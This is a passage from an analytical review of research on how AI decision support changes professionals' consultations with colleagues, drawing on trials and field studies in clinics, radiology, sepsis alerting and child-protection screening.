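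None of these datasets includes a count of requests for advice. Hospitals are well placed to count them because every e-consult and referral leaves a dated record. If clinics received a chatbot at different times, researchers could check whether e-consults fell at each clinic afterward. They would also need to follow the patients to judge whether the questions doctors stopped asking were necessary. The records would leave out questions asked in the corridor, which are probably the easiest for a chatbot to replace.

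### What clinicians use chatbots for

The available figures show that many clinicians use AI, but not how often they use it instead of asking a colleague. The American Medical Association's headline figure, given earlier, covers every kind of AI, and OpenEvidence's figure is a count of one service's users, not a share of the profession. In *5 ways your doctor may be using AI chatbots* (Ruprecht, CNN, 2026), the head of one medical chatbot company says more than 100 million Americans were treated in a year by a doctor who used its platform. That figure is little help in judging how often the chatbot affected anyone's care, because a doctor who used it once could account for hundreds of patients.

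Ruprecht interviewed eight doctors and trainees who regularly used medical chatbots. They said they used chatbots to keep up with research, draft notes, write letters to insurers and list possible diagnoses. Using a chatbot for letters and notes does not replace consulting a colleague, but using one to list diagnoses might, and so might asking OpenEvidence the non-surgical questions that surgeons put to it. However, a surgeon without the chatbot could also have looked up the answer elsewhere or gone without it.

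One of the eight, Carolyn Kaufman, a resident at Stanford, still asks her peers for second opinions and says that they "almost never agree" with the chatbot. She is only one doctor, and she doesn't say who turns out to be right. If her experience were common, doctors who asked the chatbot but not their colleagues would often miss a disagreement worth knowing about.

The doctors also told Ruprecht that many colleagues use chatbots their hospital has not approved, sometimes with patients' records. Doctors who do this have a reason not to mention it.

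### The penalty for using AI

Doctors may keep quiet about using even approved AI tools, because colleagues think less of those who use them. *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) reports a survey of 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins, an American hospital group, in August and September 2024. Each clinician read one of three versions of a story in which a doctor assesses a patient with diabetes and recommends a new drug. Depending on the version, the doctor uses no AI, uses generative AI as the main tool for making the decision, or uses it only to verify the decision.

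| Use of AI | Clinical skill (out of 7) | Competence (out of 7) | Care experience (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.93 | 5.99 | 4.48 |
| To verify | 4.99 | 4.94 | 3.72 |
| Main tool | 3.79 | 3.71 | 3.08 |

Raters judged the doctor 2.28 points less competent for using AI as the main tool, and 1.05 points less competent for using it as a check. They still considered AI slightly useful for making assessments accurate (4.30 out of 7), and more useful if a hospital had customised it (4.96). In the study of internal medicine faculty described earlier, doctors rated AI advice as highly as a specialist's. People seem to penalise the doctor for using AI more than they penalise the advice.

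Part of the penalty may be for needing help at all. Yang and colleagues cite research in which people who sought advice of any kind looked less competent, but their experiment had no version in which the doctor asked a colleague, so we can't tell whether doctors lose more respect by using AI than by phoning a colleague. The sample was also small compared with the roughly 4,000 clinicians on the mailing list. The raters knew nothing else about the doctor, and AI has become much more common since 2024, so the penalty between colleagues who know each other may now be smaller.

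Using AI can also affect how much help a person gets from colleagues. Wu and Jiao (2026), in *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers' Helping Behaviour*, surveyed 375 employees about a coworker and then ran an experiment with written scenarios. The more people thought a coworker relied on AI, the less they helped. They tended to see the coworker as lazy or as avoiding responsibility, and the second suspicion mattered more. Both suspicions were stronger when it was hard to tell the coworker's work from the AI's, as is often the case with a diagnosis reached with a chatbot.

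Neither study measured whether people conceal how they use AI, but the findings of both suggest a motive for doing so. A doctor who has read an LLM's rationale can present it to a specialist as their own. The specialist then believes that the doctor reached the diagnosis independently, and gives too much weight to any agreement between them. The doctor could also admit to using AI but say that it was only a check, when it actually supplied the diagnosis. The specialist can't tell from the conversation, and the doctor loses less respect than by admitting the AI's full role. Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, the doctor decides before consulting the AI, so it would be true that the AI was only a check.

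If AI use were visible to everyone, people would not have to admit to it. One participant in Chow and colleagues' study was more willing to ask for help in the shared workspace because "they already know that I'm using AI". However, that study measured only willingness to ask, and Wu and Jiao's findings on willingness to help suggest that colleagues might respond less generously when they see the AI use. A colleague added to a long chat with an AI would also have to read through it to find the question.

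### Routine questions and the consult culture

Asking colleagues less would sometimes be welcome. A specialist who no longer has to answer the same question about a standard dose has more time for difficult patients, and the person asking is spared some embarrassment. *How asking for help can benefit (or hurt) your job review* (University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, 2021) describes research which found that employees who asked for help in order to master a task received better performance ratings, while colleagues and supervisors thought less of those who wanted someone else to solve the problem immediately. If AI took over only requests for ready-made answers, colleagues might consult each other less often but to better effect.

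Chow and colleagues favour this kind of shift, towards questions where people offer something distinctive, but their results don't show it. AI reduced help-seeking least for looking up facts, the most routine of the four tasks, and most for generating ideas, where a colleague's different way of thinking should be especially useful. It is also hard to judge whether an AI's ideas are good enough.

The person asking may not know which questions are routine. The doctor treating the hypothetical sepsis patient might have asked a chatbot which antibiotic to use and received a correct answer. A specialist hearing the same question might have asked why the doctor suspected sepsis, and the answer might have led them to the seizure. A chatbot can ask such questions too, but often just answers the one it was given.

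Christopher Peterson, a physician at the University of North Carolina, doubts that AI will displace much consultation. He argues in *In AI we trust* (2026) that doctors have had guidelines, hospital protocols and searchable reference works for years and still consult specialists constantly. In his account, they are seldom looking for information. A young doctor wants reassurance from someone experienced. A hospital doctor with 30 patients knows how to treat most of their problems but doesn't have the time. Some hospitals require a consultation for certain infections regardless of the doctor's skill. Other doctors ask because they fear missing something or want a specialist to share the responsibility, as when they expect surgeons to turn a patient down but want the refusal to come from the surgeons.

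This "consult culture" explains well why better reference works did not end consultation, but it is less reliable for predicting the effect of AI. Unlike a reference work, which describes a disease in general, a chatbot can respond to the details of one patient and to follow-up questions. Peterson also says that AI's information is arguably worse than what doctors already have. That claim has not held up well, since the OpenAI model in the *Science* study outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency records.

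The reasons he gives for consulting also suggest that AI's effects will vary. AI could help a doctor who is short of time, and may reassure one who fears having missed something. It cannot satisfy a hospital rule that requires a specialist, or share the responsibility. If he is right about motives, AI will reduce some kinds of consultation more than others, and many of those that remain will be requested mainly for protection. That is a less attractive outcome than specialists being free to concentrate on hard cases. He argues from experience and does not count how often each motive applies.

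### What a consultation supplies besides information

Of the benefits of asking colleagues, belonging has the most direct evidence. In Zhao's survey, help from AI made newcomers' work faster, while help from colleagues strengthened their social bonds and their sense of being part of the organisation. This matters in a hospital partly because a doctor who knows the radiologist will find it easier to phone about a doubtful scan.

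Researchers have measured teaching only indirectly. Employees who asked in order to learn received better ratings, but that research was published before ChatGPT, and the association does not prove that they learned more. Li, Yu and Yin (2026) linked strong networks of mentors to employees' creativity through tacit knowledge, which people pick up from others and rarely write down. The link was stronger among people who worked more with AI. This suggests that AI and mentors can complement each other, but creativity at work is very different from clinical judgement. A better test would compare how well trainees handle cases without AI after a year with or without chatbots.

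Experts in the earlier comparisons used local knowledge. Tumour boards knew which treatments their hospital lacked, and Stanford's specialists considered a patient's insurance. Chow and colleagues came close to testing whether people consult colleagues for such knowledge. If they do, an AI with access to the company's files should reduce help-seeking more than a general one, but it did not. Participants may have thought the files left out what colleagues knew, as one suggested when describing a colleague's memory of a shared project. Or they may have had other reasons why they would have asked colleagues.

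Peterson argues that shared responsibility matters, but no study has measured its effect. An experiment could let doctors choose whether to get the same advice from an AI or a specialist, and vary whether the specialist's name would appear in the patient's record. If doctors chose the specialist much more often when the name would appear, they would be looking for someone to share responsibility for the decision, and a more accurate chatbot would do little to change that.

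## Trials in working clinics and child protection services

When professionals use AI on real cases, researchers can follow what happens to the child or patient afterwards, and the professionals can talk to colleagues as they normally would. But researchers rarely know for certain which decision was right, and they record little of what colleagues say to each other.

### A risk score for child protection teams

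*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes the best test so far of AI advice in a real group discussion, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county. When someone there reports suspected abuse or neglect, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning to decide whether to send an investigator. One member looks up the family's records, another takes notes, and the team talks until everyone agrees. They send an investigator in about 30% of cases.

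Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned each reported household to one of two groups. The team could see a risk score for every child in one group, while the same screen showed no score for children in the other. A household stayed in its group if someone reported it again. The analysis covers 4,681 children. Teams did not have to use the score, but they wrote it down for at least 73% of the children who had one.

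The score ran from 1 to 20 and estimated how likely the authorities were to place the child in foster care within two years. A score of 1 meant a chance below 0.5%, 15 meant 14% and 20 meant 48%. The screen also displayed these percentages, but teams seem to have discussed only the score. Workers got no explanation of why a particular child scored high or low, but they knew that the model relied mainly on the household's past contact with child protection services and had no access to the new allegation. Their training covered cases where this matters, such as a clear allegation that a child with no record has been sexually abused, which state law requires them to investigate.

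By contrast, the doctor treating the hypothetical sepsis patient had an explanation of the score but no reminder of what the score left out.

Grimon and Mills used the children's hospital records to build an index of harm from six kinds of visit, such as those for injuries or drug exposure. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, a small difference that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower in this group, at about 13 per 100 children compared with 17, but this difference was not statistically significant on its own (p = 0.068). The share of children with the most extreme harm was 60% lower, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

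The teams achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, not by investigating more families or more of those with high scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it had not. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also seem to have come to less harm.

The score did not significantly change how long teams talked, but it made their notes more likely to contain words about time, such as "new" or "prior" (by 4.3 percentage points), and perhaps more likely to mention siblings or custody (by 4.1 points, which could be due to chance). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised the family's history and left the team free to consider how the new allegation fitted it. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty, which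 supports this account. However, the notes are only one member's record of the conversation.

An investigation can be intrusive and traumatic for a family. Without the score, teams investigated Black children of below-average predicted risk about 60 percentage points more often than other children of similar risk. This gap almost disappeared when teams had the score. However, the trial included only 170 Black children, and some groups in this comparison had as few as 23. The researchers found no sign that the Black children whom teams stopped investigating came to more harm, but they could easily have missed it in a sample this small.

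Most teams had four to six members. The reduction in harm looked somewhat greater in larger teams, but the difference could be due to chance. Larger teams did achieve greater benefits for some disadvantaged groups. The trial did not assign team sizes at random or include workers who decided alone, so it cannot show that discussion made the score more useful. In laboratory studies, groups had relied on AI more than individuals did, but these teams didn't follow the score mechanically, perhaps because they knew it covered only part of what they had to decide.

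The paper's abstract goes further, concluding that workers with the score would outperform the algorithm alone. On harm to children, the workers did slightly better than the most favourable estimate for the algorithm, but the difference could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the workers, because the algorithm was not given the allegation. It therefore provides little evidence about Emanuel and his co-authors' case for letting AI decide alone, which concerns systems that receive most of what the doctor knows.

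### A second check in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years plus a supervised internship and often have no senior doctor to ask. In February 2024 Penda added a tool called AI Consult to its electronic records. Pressing a button sent the notes on a visit to an OpenAI model, which returned feedback.

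Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, examined 258,106 visits and interviewed or surveyed 42 staff. Use of the tool rose from 4% of visits to 47% in eight months. Clinicians tended to skip it when a case looked familiar and they felt sure what to do. One compared using it in such cases to entering one plus one into a calculator. Skipping the tool saves time, but it also means that nobody checks for mistakes the clinician does not suspect.

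Clinicians could ask for a long answer, with possible diagnoses and a teaching point, or a single paragraph of practical steps. They chose the single paragraph in 61% of uses and the long answer in 15%.

Thirteen of the staff said the tool had reduced the time they spent getting second opinions from colleagues. One recalled that moving from room to room to consult a colleague "used to happen a lot". This is unusually direct testimony that AI can replace consultation in a working clinic. The paper counts the change as time saved, which may be right, but nobody recorded how many conversations stopped or whether any of them would have changed a patient's treatment.

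In January 2025, Penda replaced the button with a version that runs in the background. Each time the clinician finishes an important part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends what they have written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a message that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they can still reject the advice.

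Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the check right. It first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. The final version shows its reasons earlier, so the clinician can change the plan without having to correct what the patient has heard.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without this version across 39,849 visits. Independent doctors who read a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one avoided for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

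Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of AI-group visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% during the study. But a missing vital sign is enough to trigger a red alert, so some of the improvement may have been in record-keeping. The doctors who counted errors relied on the same records, so better notes could have made care look better even if it hadn't changed. Everyone who wrote the study worked for Penda, OpenAI or, in one case, the county government.

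Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later tested whether patients benefited from the tool in a randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026). They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. The two groups of officers were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference too could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

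The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* emphasizes the more favorable result in its headline. Experts who reviewed 2,000 records were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had AI. These ratings have the same weakness as the earlier ones, since a prompt to write more can improve a record without improving the decision. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which suggests that the officers prescribed somewhat differently. But the trial found no clear improvement in the treatment of fever, high blood pressure or child malnutrition.

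One reason may be how officers responded to the alerts. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of red-alert advice and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their response unjustified in 716 cases (71.6%). In at least 289 of these, officers had followed the advice partly, because they fully followed or fully rejected it in only 427 cases overall.

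Sivaraman and colleagues saw similar negotiation in intensive care, but here a panel judged the compromises and often thought them wrong. Underreliance can apparently mean accepting only part of good advice. The software could get an officer to acknowledge the rationale, but evidently it often failed to persuade them to follow all of the advice.

The typical consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Patients never saw the tool's screen, and they were equally satisfied with or without the tool. Officers from both groups worked in the same clinics, and the researchers list informal exchange between them as a limitation, because it could have improved care in the comparison group and hidden some of the tool's benefit. The trial did not measure how much officers talked to one another.

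AI Consult can also lead a clinician to consult a specialist. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping her detect a possible heart defect in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis. The trial offers little evidence on how often this happens. Officers in the trial referred 34% of eligible young children to nutritionists with AI and 29% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

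### Chatbots that question the patient first

In many Chinese hospitals, patients go straight to a specialist without seeing a primary care doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot called PreA that takes the patient's history and writes the missing letter. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or go straight to the specialist. PreA's results were similar with and without staff help.

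Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot. It then proposed one to three diagnoses, with evidence for and against each, and produced a report for the specialist that covered the history, preliminary diagnoses, and suggested tests and treatment. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading the report, so they are unlikely to have weighed the evidence for several diagnoses.

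Consultations took 3.14 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot beforehand and 4.41 minutes for those who had not, a reduction of 28.7%. The chatbot users nevertheless found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating this 3.99 out of 5 compared with 3.44, and thought the doctor more attentive. Including their time with the chatbot, they talked for longer in total but spent less time talking to a person. Patients knew whether they had used the chatbot, so some may have given higher ratings out of enthusiasm for it. The trial did not test whether chatbot users received better treatment.

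Specialists rated the chatbot's report at 3.69 out of 5 for its value in coordinating care, and the comparison report at 1.73. But the comparison report contained only the patient's age and sex, so almost any history would have been more useful. The trial shows that a chatbot can fill a gap where no colleague had written a referral, but not that its report is as good as a colleague's referral.

Tao and colleagues also checked whether specialists had simply adopted the AI's conclusions. Software could not distinguish notes written after reading a PreA report from notes written without one. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that specialists had not simply adopted the conclusions, but it is weaker than that. Specialists read the report on the patient's phone, which the researchers arranged to prevent copying into the notes. More than a quarter of the notes in a later comparison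 had no diagnosis to compare. And if the AI usually suggests what the doctor would have written anyway, comparing averages would not reveal reliance on it. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, so the suggestions apparently had some influence.

Google's AMIE, a medical chatbot based on its Gemini models, did a similar job at a primary care practice in Boston. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes how 100 patients typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a doctor watched for safety problems. AMIE gave each patient a list of possible diagnoses to discuss. The clinician seeing the patient received the transcript, a summary and the same list, but not AMIE's treatment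 plan or the intermediate reasoning it produced during the chat.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, although many of those eventual diagnoses came from the clinicians themselves. Clinicians returned 60 surveys about the visits. In 16, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. In 25 of the other 44, they said it had definitely or probably changed what they did, which is about a quarter of all 98 visits. Every patient used AMIE, so the study cannot show whether the changes were improvements.

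In interviews, ten clinicians said they spent less of the visit collecting facts and more of it verifying them, and had more time for counselling. They said patients arrived with a clearer account of their problem, which they thought led to more collaborative decisions. This is plausible, and the full transcript helps because a clinician can check what the patient said. But the researchers chose the ten clinicians who had seen the most patients in the study, and did not compare the length or content of their visits with ordinary ones.

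Twenty-six of the patients had appointments with residents, doctors in training who must settle the plan with a senior doctor. The researchers sent the transcript only to the resident, so the senior doctor would have known only those AMIE suggestions that the resident chose to repeat. This is the same situation as the sepsis telephone call, but in a real clinic and with the original AI output on file. The study does not report what the residents passed on.

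### Separating the reasons from the advice

None of these studies compared a group given advice and an explanation with a group given the same advice alone, so they cannot show what the explanation added.

| Study | What professionals saw with AI | What the comparison group saw |
|---|---|---|
| Grimon and Mills | A risk score, without reasons | The same screen without a score |
| Korom and colleagues, Agweyu and colleagues | A colour, a rationale and a suggested action | No AI output |
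| Tao and colleagues | The history, with suggested diagnoses, tests and treatment | The patient's age and sex |
| Brodeur and colleagues | A transcript, a summary and possible diagnoses | No comparison group |

If AI Consult reduced errors, clinicians may have found its rationale convincing, or the red colour may have prompted them to look again. PreA's report may have shortened consultations because of its diagnoses, or only because specialists no longer had to ask routine questions, such as when the pain began.

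The child protection trial comes closest to isolating the effect of one element, but that element is the score rather than an explanation. For 11% of the children in the score group, the team tried to look up the score and found it temporarily unavailable. Those children fared about as well as the comparison group, which suggests that the benefit came from seeing a score and not from the routine of checking. Grimon and Mills still cannot exclude that seeing any number would have prompted teams to consider the family's history. The trial does show that advice can help a group without reasons for each case, at least when its members know what the advice is based on. Reasons might have helped further by exposing outdated records, or they might have drawn attention back to the family's history and away from the new allegation.

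Brodeur and colleagues doubt that clinicians would benefit from seeing AMIE's intermediate reasoning, because AMIE's confidence during the chat was unrelated to whether it was right. This is a good reason not to show clinicians the confidence, but a weaker reason not to show them the reasoning, which might reveal that AMIE had misread an answer. The study did not test the effect of showing either.

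Penda could easily run the missing experiment by showing half of its red alerts with the rationale and half with only the suggested action. Detecting a reduction in treatment failures would take an enormous trial, since even the full tool had no clear effect on them. But about 1,100 alerts in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in full acceptance of the advice from 20% to 25%. The trial would need more alerts if each officer tends to respond the same way every time. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, and about a third of visits with the tool begin with a red alert, so they could collect 1,100 per group in a week or two. A panel would still have to judge whether the officers had accepted the right advice, and someone would have to ask the officers what they then told their colleagues.

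## Observation and interviews in hospitals and child welfare offices

Grimon and Mills knew about the Colorado teams' conversations only from one member's notes. Researchers who sit in the room can see who asks for a reason, who gives one and what the next person does with it. But their studies usually cover a single site and a small number of people, with no record of which decisions turned out to be right. Interviews are easier to arrange, but they capture what people remember or expect, which may differ from what they do.

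### Three clinicians and a video

The fullest account of professionals asking for an AI's reasons comes from a Norwegian hospital clinic that screens infants for cerebral palsy, a movement disorder that begins in early childhood. In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?*, Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues (2026) followed the developers of a prediction system for 18 months and spent 73 hours observing the three clinicians who tried it. No blood test or other marker reveals the condition early, and specialists can usually diagnose it with confidence only between the ages of one and two. They rely on long experience of watching babies move, which one of them called a "gut feeling".

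The system analyses a three-minute video of the infant and gives a risk between 0 and 100%. The developers first asked the clinicians what explanation they would need to trust the system, but got no useful answer. They then decided to show the clinicians predictions without explanations and wait for questions. The head of the clinic agreed to a test on ten infants, and the team recruited nine. The clinicians could see each prediction only after they had decided on the child's further care.

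The first infant's predicted risk was 1%. The clinicians had already reached the same conclusion, and they shrugged. The second infant also scored 1%, but the clinicians had noticed some slightly worrying signs, and a specialist the paper calls Hanne had decided to see the child again in three months. She was bothered by how certain the model's prediction was. "Is it possible for me to see what the model has seen?" she asked. She wanted to know whether she and the model were thinking alike.

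The developers worked out how to answer her by watching the clinicians disagree. One clinician saw signs of cerebral palsy in an infant, but her two colleagues did not. She went to the point in the video where she had noticed them and played about ten seconds, pointing at the screen. After the third replay, both colleagues said they could see the signs too, and the three agreed on a follow-up appointment. Kempt and Nagel imagine doctors settling a disagreement by exchanging reasons. In this case the video served as the reason, and nobody described the signs in words.

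The developers then added a graph showing the predicted risk for each five-second stretch of the video. The third infant's overall risk was 8%, but the graph rose in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague replayed that part and found a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence when nothing else is wrong. They still thought the child was healthy. Hanne said she could now compare what she saw with the model's output. The developers had expected to need methods such as SHAP and were surprised that the clinicians never demanded an explanation of the model's inner workings.

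The graph consists of the model's own predictions, so it represents the model's output accurately, but like a heat map, it doesn't show what the model detected. The clinicians guessed that it was the fist, but the model may have responded to another movement in the same seconds. Sporsem and colleagues recognise the danger that clinicians will project their own reasoning onto the system and start to treat it almost as a peer. Still, the clinicians could check for themselves whether the child showed a worrying sign at that moment, which mattered more for their decision than what the model had reacted to.

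The clinicians seriously disagreed with the prediction only for the eighth infant, whose predicted risk was 76% although they considered it low. "My first thought is: what did I miss?" said Hanne. She watched the video again and formally assessed the infant's movements, and the child did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they wanted to watch the child more closely.

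The developers concluded that they had found an explanation that worked. The episode shows that a high score with a graph can make experts look again, but Hanne might have done so after the score alone. Sporsem and colleagues judge success by the clinicians' trust and do not report which infants later developed cerebral palsy, so the closer watch may have been a benefit or a needless worry for the parents. Two of the paper's four authors were also informants in the study, and the hospital, the university and one of those two authors may profit from the system.

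This kind of explanation has an advantage when one professional consults another, because a colleague who receives the video and the time of the suspicious movement can examine the same evidence as the first clinician. In the hypothetical sepsis case, the specialist was told only that "her lactate is up", not what all three bars showed. The explanation helps only if the colleague can recognise the sign, a skill found mainly in Norway's largest hospitals.

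### Radiologists and unexplained marks

A much larger field study came to a similar conclusion about checking. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) spent ten months and more than 500 hours observing 40 radiologists in three departments of an American teaching hospital. Each department used a different AI tool, one for lung cancer, one for breast cancer and one for the age of children's bones. The radiologists formed an opinion before clicking to see the AI's result, which often contradicted theirs. None of the tools provided an explanation.

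Only the lung radiologists regularly took the results into account. Their tool drew circles on a CT scan around possible nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The circles usually did not match the radiologist's own findings. The radiologist would zoom in on an unexpected circle, scroll through the neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare the area with older scans. One radiologist, Dr T, saw three circles in places he had not marked. He examined each one, accepted two and rejected the third.

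Lebovitz and colleagues call this "AI interrogation", although the radiologists were examining the scan itself. They checked whether they could find a nodule inside the circle the tool had drawn, but never learned why the tool had drawn it. In the breast cancer and bone age departments, radiologists either ignored the AI's results or accepted them without much reflection.

The images may be part of the reason. A CT scan is a stack of thin slices that a radiologist can search in many ways, while mammograms and X-rays offer less to explore. This would fit Fok and Weld's view that being able to verify the answer is what helps. Attitudes to AI were similar in all three departments, and senior and junior radiologists used the tools in much the same way, so neither attitude nor seniority seems to explain the difference. But the departments also had different tools and different diagnoses to make,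 and with only three departments the researchers could not separate these influences.

When the AI's findings matched their own, the lung radiologists finished the report quickly, often with relief. One said she felt very comfortable reporting no nodules if neither she nor the AI had found any. The Norwegian clinicians reacted similarly to the first infant. A nodule that both the radiologist and the AI miss will therefore get no second look, which is the weakness Jongsma and Sand saw in treating agreement as settling the question. The observers had no follow-up results for the patients, so they could not tell how often both missed a nodule, or how often the radiologists were right to reject a circle.

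### Nurses who carried the alerts

In both of those studies, the person who saw the AI's output could also examine the evidence behind it. At Duke University's hospital in North Carolina, the doctors who made the decision never saw the output. The hospital's Sepsis Watch system calculates each adult emergency patient's risk of developing sepsis every hour. A nurse from the rapid response team, which attends to patients who are getting worse, watches the results on a tablet and phones the doctor in charge about anyone at high risk. The nurse is not allowed to diagnose sepsis, and the doctor decides whether to treat the patient.

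In *The Human Body is a Black Box* (2019), Sendak, Futoma and colleagues explain why they designed the system this way. An earlier alert system had sent more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its notifications. A telephone call from a nurse would be harder to dismiss and would let someone screen the alerts first. They made no deliberate effort to explain the predictions, because experts often disagree about who has sepsis, the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause, and doctors already rely on laboratory tests without knowing exactly how they work. Alex John London defends opaque AI on similar grounds.

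The team tested the model on the hospital's own patients, presented its successes and failures at staff meetings and wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet in the style of a drug label. They did this instead of explaining each alert, and told users on the sheet that the model gives no rationale for a high score. At the threshold for a high-risk alert, about one flagged patient in five was a true case (a positive predictive value of 20%).

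A doctor who hears that a patient is at high risk will naturally ask why. Dina Sarro, one of the Duke nurses, found the question awkward. "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm," she says in the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. Some doctors responded to the calls with indifference or suspicion, which was understandable, since four out of five high-risk alerts were false.

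The nurses found ways to get doctors to listen. According to HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through*, they called when the doctor was likely to be receptive, and sometimes discussed several patients together to avoid repeated interruptions. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" in *Repairing Innovation*, their study of the project, because the software had disrupted the usual relations between staff and someone had to repair them. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, which introduces a talk with Sarro, mentions power dynamics and the flow of information among the things that needed repair. The work was emotionally tiring, and a nurse who vouches for an alert may also be blamed for it.

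Some of this effort gave doctors better grounds for a decision, and some only made them more willing to listen. Choosing a quiet moment to call makes a doctor more likely to act on an alert, whether it is true or false. But Sendak and colleagues also report that the nurses learned to put the information on the screen into context, and a nurse who has read the patient's record may be able to give the doctor clinical reasons for concern. The doctor could weigh these as the nurse's own reasons. If the doctor mistook them for an explanation of the model's alert, the explanation would be plausible, but nobody would have checked whether it was faithful to the model.

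The evidence on Sepsis Watch comes from 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. The observers thought that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience. But most of the paper's authors had helped build the system, and the university had licensed the model to a company. The paper describes how staff came to use the system and leaves patient outcomes to a separate trial.

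### Call screeners and their supervisors

Child protection staff also share scores that come without reasons. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and recommend to a supervisor whether to investigate. A program gives them a risk score from 1 to 20. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) observed and interviewed these workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The workers discussed the scores with colleagues and supervisors.

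The workers compared the score with what they knew about the family and the allegation, much of which the model did not have. They also knew that the model predicted what might happen to the child over a long period, while they had to decide whether the allegation called for an investigation now. How they used the score also depended on what they believed the model could do and on pressure from the organisation to take the score into account.

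A team in this position can easily produce its own explanation. If a screener guesses that an old report against a relative raised the score, and convinces the supervisor, they may discount the score for a reason unrelated to how the model works. The Colorado teams had some protection against this because their training covered what the score was based on. The Allegheny study shows what workers consider when they discuss a score, but it had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether discussion led to better decisions.

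### Two explanations for one prediction

Different methods can explain the same prediction differently, which computer scientists call the disagreement problem. An explanation therefore does not always settle why a model made a prediction. For the invented sepsis patient, lactate accounted for 9 or 11 percentage points of the risk, depending on the method. When several factors matter about equally, two methods may rank them differently or list different factors.

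Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, asked seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care what they thought of conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The researchers showed them a prototype that predicts patient deterioration up to eight hours ahead and lists the three main factors behind the prediction according to each of two explanation methods. For one patient, the first method's top factor was the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm, but the second method did not list that sign. For the other patient, both methods listed the sign but ranked it differently.

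The conflicts did not worry the clinicians much. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation mainly as a prompt to review the patient, to be considered along with everything else they knew. Three pointed out that different evidence can lead to the same decision. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and one nurse said she would take an alert seriously even if the explanation was not very good.

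This tolerance is sensible if the alert only sends someone to the bedside. But Rahman and colleagues deliberately chose cases where the prediction was right. On a ward, nobody knows in advance whether a prediction is right, and a conflict between two explanations might be one of the few signs that it is unreliable. The study can't show whether clinicians would notice that sign or how they would respond.

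The clinicians also could not judge which explanation was faithful. One senior doctor preferred a method because its factors fitted "my ground truth", and alignment with a clinician's own thinking was one of the strongest influences on trust. Choosing explanations this way makes it harder for clinicians to discover when their own view is wrong. The choice of method could also mislead a colleague, because a specialist who hears only the top factor over the telephone would hear a different reason depending on which method the hospital had installed, and would not know that another one existed.

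One junior doctor in the study expected such tools to become "bargaining chips" between clinical teams, believing that people will always trust data in black and white over someone's intuition. Only this participant raised the point, and it was a prediction about other people's behaviour. The Duke doctors questioned unexplained alerts, which suggests that people do not always trust data over intuition. An alert with a list of factors might be harder to resist, particularly for a nurse whose objection is that the patient looks well.

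### What clinicians say they need

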